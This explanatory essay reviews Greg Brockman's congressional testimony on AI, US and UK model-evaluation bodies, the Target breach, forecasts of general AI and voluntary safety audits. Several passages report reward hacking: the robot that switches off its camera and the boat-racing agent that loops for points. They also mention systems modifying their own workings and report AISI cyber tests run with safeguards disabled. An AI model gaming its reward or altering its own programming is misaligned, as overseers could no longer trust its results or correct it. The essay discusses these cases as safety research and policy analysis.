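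The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses AI systems from American companies and foreign adversaries. Some of its other duties are closer to advocacy, such as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Those duties give the center some reason to go easy on American models.

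The US center for AI safety has a small budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials described to the Associated Press a new arrangement in which the center reports informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would politicise its findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and money.

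The story also claimed, too broadly, that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and on 24 November, after the story appeared, it asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. But the models NIST names in its 2026 notices are Chinese ones with open weights, which the government can download and test without asking the developer. These notices are useful, but the public still knows less about the American models that more Americans use.

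Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to what Brockman described, because it builds realistic tests and publishes results for leading American models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

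The network was still easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. It did so for all three, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the safeguards cannot explain why the older one failed.

The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So even a relatively well-funded evaluator did not foresee a rapid change that it was able to measure. The test may not stay useful for long, since a later model cannot improve on a perfect success rate, only on time or cost.

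### Access and secrecy in the United States

Governments depend on laboratories for access to closed models, and a laboratory that can refuse a test has some control over the test's terms. A DARPA contest avoids part of this problem because teams choose to enter, but it provides no information about companies that do not enter.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The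 30-day limit looks like a compromise with the AI companies.

Brockman had asked for public data, but the order provides for very little. It sets up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require any disclosure to the public.

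Officials finished the framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing for information about it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government told the group it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused to release the records despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

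It is reasonable for officials to keep the questions in their hacking tests secret, because developers could train models on them and attackers might learn from them. This reasoning hardly applies to the rules for taking part or to a summary of the results. ABC News made a comparison to car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company may learn how its own model scored, but the public cannot read the rules under which the company submitted it.

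## Safety and the distance to general AI

Brockman's third request was for industry and government to coordinate on safety, security and ethics while AI was still at an early stage. He wrote that developers should consider these "as early as possible" and "bake these into the technologies". He did not define the terms, but in AI, safety usually means that a system does not cause harm by accident, and security means that attackers cannot take it over. Ethics covers questions such as whose values a system follows and whether it treats people fairly. How early developers need to start depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive, which Brockman guessed could take anywhere from ten to a hundred years.

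### The internet and the Target breach

Brockman argued for starting early by comparing AI to the internet. He wrote that engineers had built the internet with security "as an afterthought" and that companies were still dealing with the consequences. His account is broadly right. The early internet connected a small number of institutions that mostly trusted one another, and its email system had no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Engineers later added checks and encryption, but they had to avoid breaking the millions of systems that already relied on the old rules.

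Brockman gave the example of the retailer Target, which he said hackers had breached because of "insecure communication protocols" (protocols are the rules by which computers exchange data). In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report from the subcommittee's parent, the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructed the attack from press reports and expert analyses. Its account does not support Brockman's explanation.

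The thieves began by sending infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and stealing its login details for Target's network. Fazio reportedly used a free security program that did not scan for threats in real time. Target rarely asked small contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The thieves then moved from the contractor's part of the network to the cash registers, probably because Target had not properly separated the two. Their software copied card data from the registers' memory before the registers encrypted it. Target's security software raised several alarms, but the company's staff did not act on them.

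An insecure protocol appears only at the end, when the thieves used FTP, an old method of transferring files, to send the data out in plain text. The thieves chose that method themselves, and a more secure one would have hidden the stolen data from eavesdroppers without helping Target's customers. Brockman could perhaps have blamed the infected emails on the weaknesses of email, but the committee's staff did not report that the thieves had forged a sender's address.

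The Target breach is better evidence that an AI developer could build good safeguards and still have an accident if nobody responded to the warnings. Target's security software worked, but people ignored its alerts.

Brockman used the analogy again in 2018, without mentioning Target, according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He compared thinking about general AI then to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, and said the whole process might happen much faster this time. This version is stronger because it explains why people might not have decades to make repairs. But nobody in the 1950s knew enough about the future internet to secure it, so it is fair to ask what anyone could usefully do about general AI in 2016.

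### The research and the Partnership

Brockman's best answer to that objection was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper of June 2016 that he called a roadmap for safety research. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google, who soon moved to OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. The paper concerns accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend, and most of its examples involve a cleaning robot. It sets out five problems:

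- **Negative side effects:** a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to move a box across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** a robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** a robot experimenting with ways to mop must never try putting the wet mop in an electrical socket.
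- **Distributional shift:** a robot that learned to clean offices behaves dangerously on a factory floor.

OpenAI published a real case of reward hacking three weeks after the hearing. Brockman described it in written answers to House members, printed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score, and expected it to finish the race quickly. Instead, it circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. Brockman explained that the designers had wanted the system to follow the spirit of the game, which was much harder to program than the score.

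This supports his case for starting early, since researchers could study the problem in a game where nothing was at stake. It does not show that a remedy tested in a game would work in a far more capable system. The paper also covers little of the rest of Brockman's heading, because it leaves deliberate misuse and most ethical questions to other researchers.

Brockman's other example of coordination was the Partnership on AI. He listed it with OpenAI among the non-profits forming to ensure that research was "done responsibly and beneficially". Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had announced it two months before the hearing as a forum for studying AI's effects and recommending good practice. They promised half the board seats to people from outside the companies. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, took one of those seats in January 2017.

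The Partnership could not make its members do anything, and its founders said they did not intend it to lobby governments. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of member companies. One departing member's view does not prove that the Partnership had no influence, but senators would have been wrong to treat it as a substitute for oversight.

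### Brockman's remedy and the other witnesses' concerns

Brockman's only safety recommendation was to hold the regular meetings between officials and AI companies that the White House report had already proposed. The laboratories would learn from these meetings what to monitor in their own work, and could then give the government the "telemetry", or readings, it needed to adjust its policies.

In his written statement, Brockman did not ask for licences, mandatory tests or liability rules. He seems to have gone slightly further in his spoken remarks. Engadget reported that he wanted industry, government and academia to establish safety, security and ethics standards together, though this is a reporter's paraphrase and does not mention enforcement.

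Meetings were a reasonable start in 2016, when officials knew little about the technology and would have struggled to write good rules for it. But the plan depended on companies reporting on themselves, and they could stop whenever the results became embarrassing. The plan also dealt mainly with keeping government informed, and Brockman did not say what officials should do if the results were alarming.

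Horvitz gave the senators a much fuller account of the risks, covering jobs, accidents, autonomous decisions, bias, manipulation, privacy and cybersecurity. He wrote that judges were already consulting predictive models about bail, and that such models could repeat biases in the data used to build them. Attackers could plant false examples in the data from which a system learned. Someone could build a system to influence people's beliefs without their noticing. He even mentioned the fear that a system might modify its own workings, and considered this a subject for research.

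Some of his remedies were technical, such as verification, in which engineers prove that a program will stay within certain limits. His policy advice was nearly as mild as Brockman's. He wanted government, industry and civil society to develop guidelines, and thought formal industry standards might make sense later if they did not impede innovation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that was not on the panel, sent the committee a statement. According to EPIC's *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the group asked for "algorithmic transparency" to make AI accountable. The term usually means that people can find out how a program reached a decision about them. EPIC was also in court with the Federal Aviation Administration over drone surveillance. It was concerned with systems already in use and what the public could learn about them. Brockman's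 meetings would have informed officials but would not have guaranteed that people affected by a system learned more about it.

### Skynet and "ten to a hundred years"

Cruz raised the more dramatic dangers himself. He asked how worried people should be about AI in general, then rephrased the question as "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Musk was right to fear "summoning the demon", which was an awkward question for Brockman because Musk co-chaired OpenAI.

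According to Route Fifty, Horvitz replied that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology, but that it was worth working on basic questions now, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Moore called current systems "idiot savants" that could search well only within limits people set for them. CRA reported that the whole panel saw no imminent threat and agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. These views are compatible, because research on a distant danger can take as long as the danger takes to arrive.

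Brockman told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register. He thought it was more important to work on questions that people could already answer, and that this work would help with later questions such as job losses.

The estimate is so wide that it is hard to disprove, which would require general AI to arrive before 30 November 2026 or still not to have arrived in late 2116. Brockman is not reported to have said which part of the range was most likely. If he meant that ten years was too short by the same factor that a hundred was too long, the middle would be about 32 years (√(10 × 100) ≈ 31.6), or 2048. But he may have meant only that nobody knew. For a senator, the useful part was the lower bound, which implied that general AI would not arrive during the next two presidential terms.

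That lower bound passed in November 2026, and whether the estimate held depends on the definition of general AI. Brockman's 2016 description required only a range of abilities and some skill at improvising. Today's leading models write software, translate and analyse images, and when they work as agents they often detect a mistake and try another approach. By that description, general AI probably arrived in less than ten years and Brockman was too cautious. By the stricter definition OpenAI adopted in 2018, it has not arrived, and his estimate still holds.

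### The House testimony of 2018

Brockman returned to Congress on 26 June 2018 to testify before two House subcommittees. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* uses OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. When a congressman asked what work he had in mind, Brockman mentioned starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites. OpenAI's definition is much harder to meet than one that only requires many abilities, because a system could be good at hundreds of tasks and still be worse than people at most paid work.

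This time he argued from computing power and gave no range of years. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's Law, the historical trend in computer hardware, the increase would have been 12-fold. He told the subcommittees that the actual increase was as if a phone battery that lasted a day had started to last 800 years.

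The figures are slightly inconsistent. Doubling every three and a half months for six years would give about a 1.6-million-fold increase, whereas a 300,000-fold increase would take about five years and four months at that rate. The error makes little difference to the argument, since either increase is far larger than a 12-fold one.

Brockman expected the trend to continue for another five years, after which the battery would last 100 million years. That implied a further increase of about 125,000 times. Outside estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, suggest that the largest training runs grew only about a hundredfold over roughly that period. Brockman did not know whether more computing power and better algorithms would be enough for AGI, and said only that "we can't confidently rule it out".

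Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress and advises it, was more sceptical. He said general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Asked about the disagreement, he agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were improving together, but argued that imitating human intelligence was much harder than it sounded, especially when nobody had properly defined it.

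Persons was right that growth in computing power alone could not establish when AGI would arrive. Computing power also grew more slowly than Brockman forecast, but AI still improved very quickly, so his advice to keep an early arrival in mind looks better now than it did in 2016. Persons could still be right about the date if AGI in the strict sense takes until 2038 or later.

Brockman was more specific about danger than he had been in 2016. He warned that AGI could change the world faster than people could react, and that a military race might push governments to deploy it before anyone had checked that it was safe. He cited OpenAI's Charter, which committed the organisation to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But his policy requests had hardly changed. He asked for better measurement and the foundations of international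 coordination, and told the House that no new agency was necessary.

### Forecasts since 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before Cruz and the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He recalled that Brockman had put AGI between 10 and 100 years away, and said OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching it during President Trump's time in office (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little over 12 years after Brockman's hearing, so Altman's prediction fell near the bottom of Brockman's range.

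Altman had also loosened the definition of AGI. He called it "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. A system could do that without outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so some of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2025 comes from the looser definition. OpenAI also had a financial interest in optimism. In the same testimony, Altman promoted Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan that is easier to justify to investors who expect AGI soon.

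Forecasters still disagreed in November 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used that term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Two days later, in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and become better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

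These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Legg was predicting a system that matches an ordinary person at mental tasks, while Erdil's dates were for beating every expert and for automating all work. OpenAI's 2018 definition falls somewhere between Legg's standard and Erdil's. Both forecasters could be right if minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and companies then needed another 13 years to automate everything else. Both forecasters' central dates are 2040 or earlier, well before the midpoint of Brockman's range even on a generous reading.

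### From licences to voluntary audits

OpenAI did not ask Congress for steadily stricter rules as AGI seemed to get closer. In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, Altman urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from developers who broke safety standards. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities. Brockman had asked for far less in 2016 and 2018. Critics suspected that licensing would help OpenAI by making it harder for smaller companies to compete.

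By May 2025 Altman had largely abandoned the idea. He told Cruz that making companies get government approval in advance would be disastrous. In his written testimony he said that AGI had to be safe and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly, but he did not ask for licences or outside audits. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and three other executives had urged a hands-off approach, and called this a "notable shift in posture" for some of them. The change of government may explain much of this shift, since Cruz and the new administration were hostile to regulation. Still, Altman asked for less oversight in the same testimony in which he predicted AGI within four years.

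Six companies have since voluntarily agreed to some of what Altman proposed in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

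The voluntary agreement goes further than Brockman's meetings because someone outside each company will examine its safety work. But a company can leave the agreement, and the June 2026 order on testing had already ruled out mandatory licensing. The timetable is also odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

Target's experience is also a reason for caution about audits. In September 2013, about two months before the thieves got in, an independent assessor certified that the company met the card industry's security standards.
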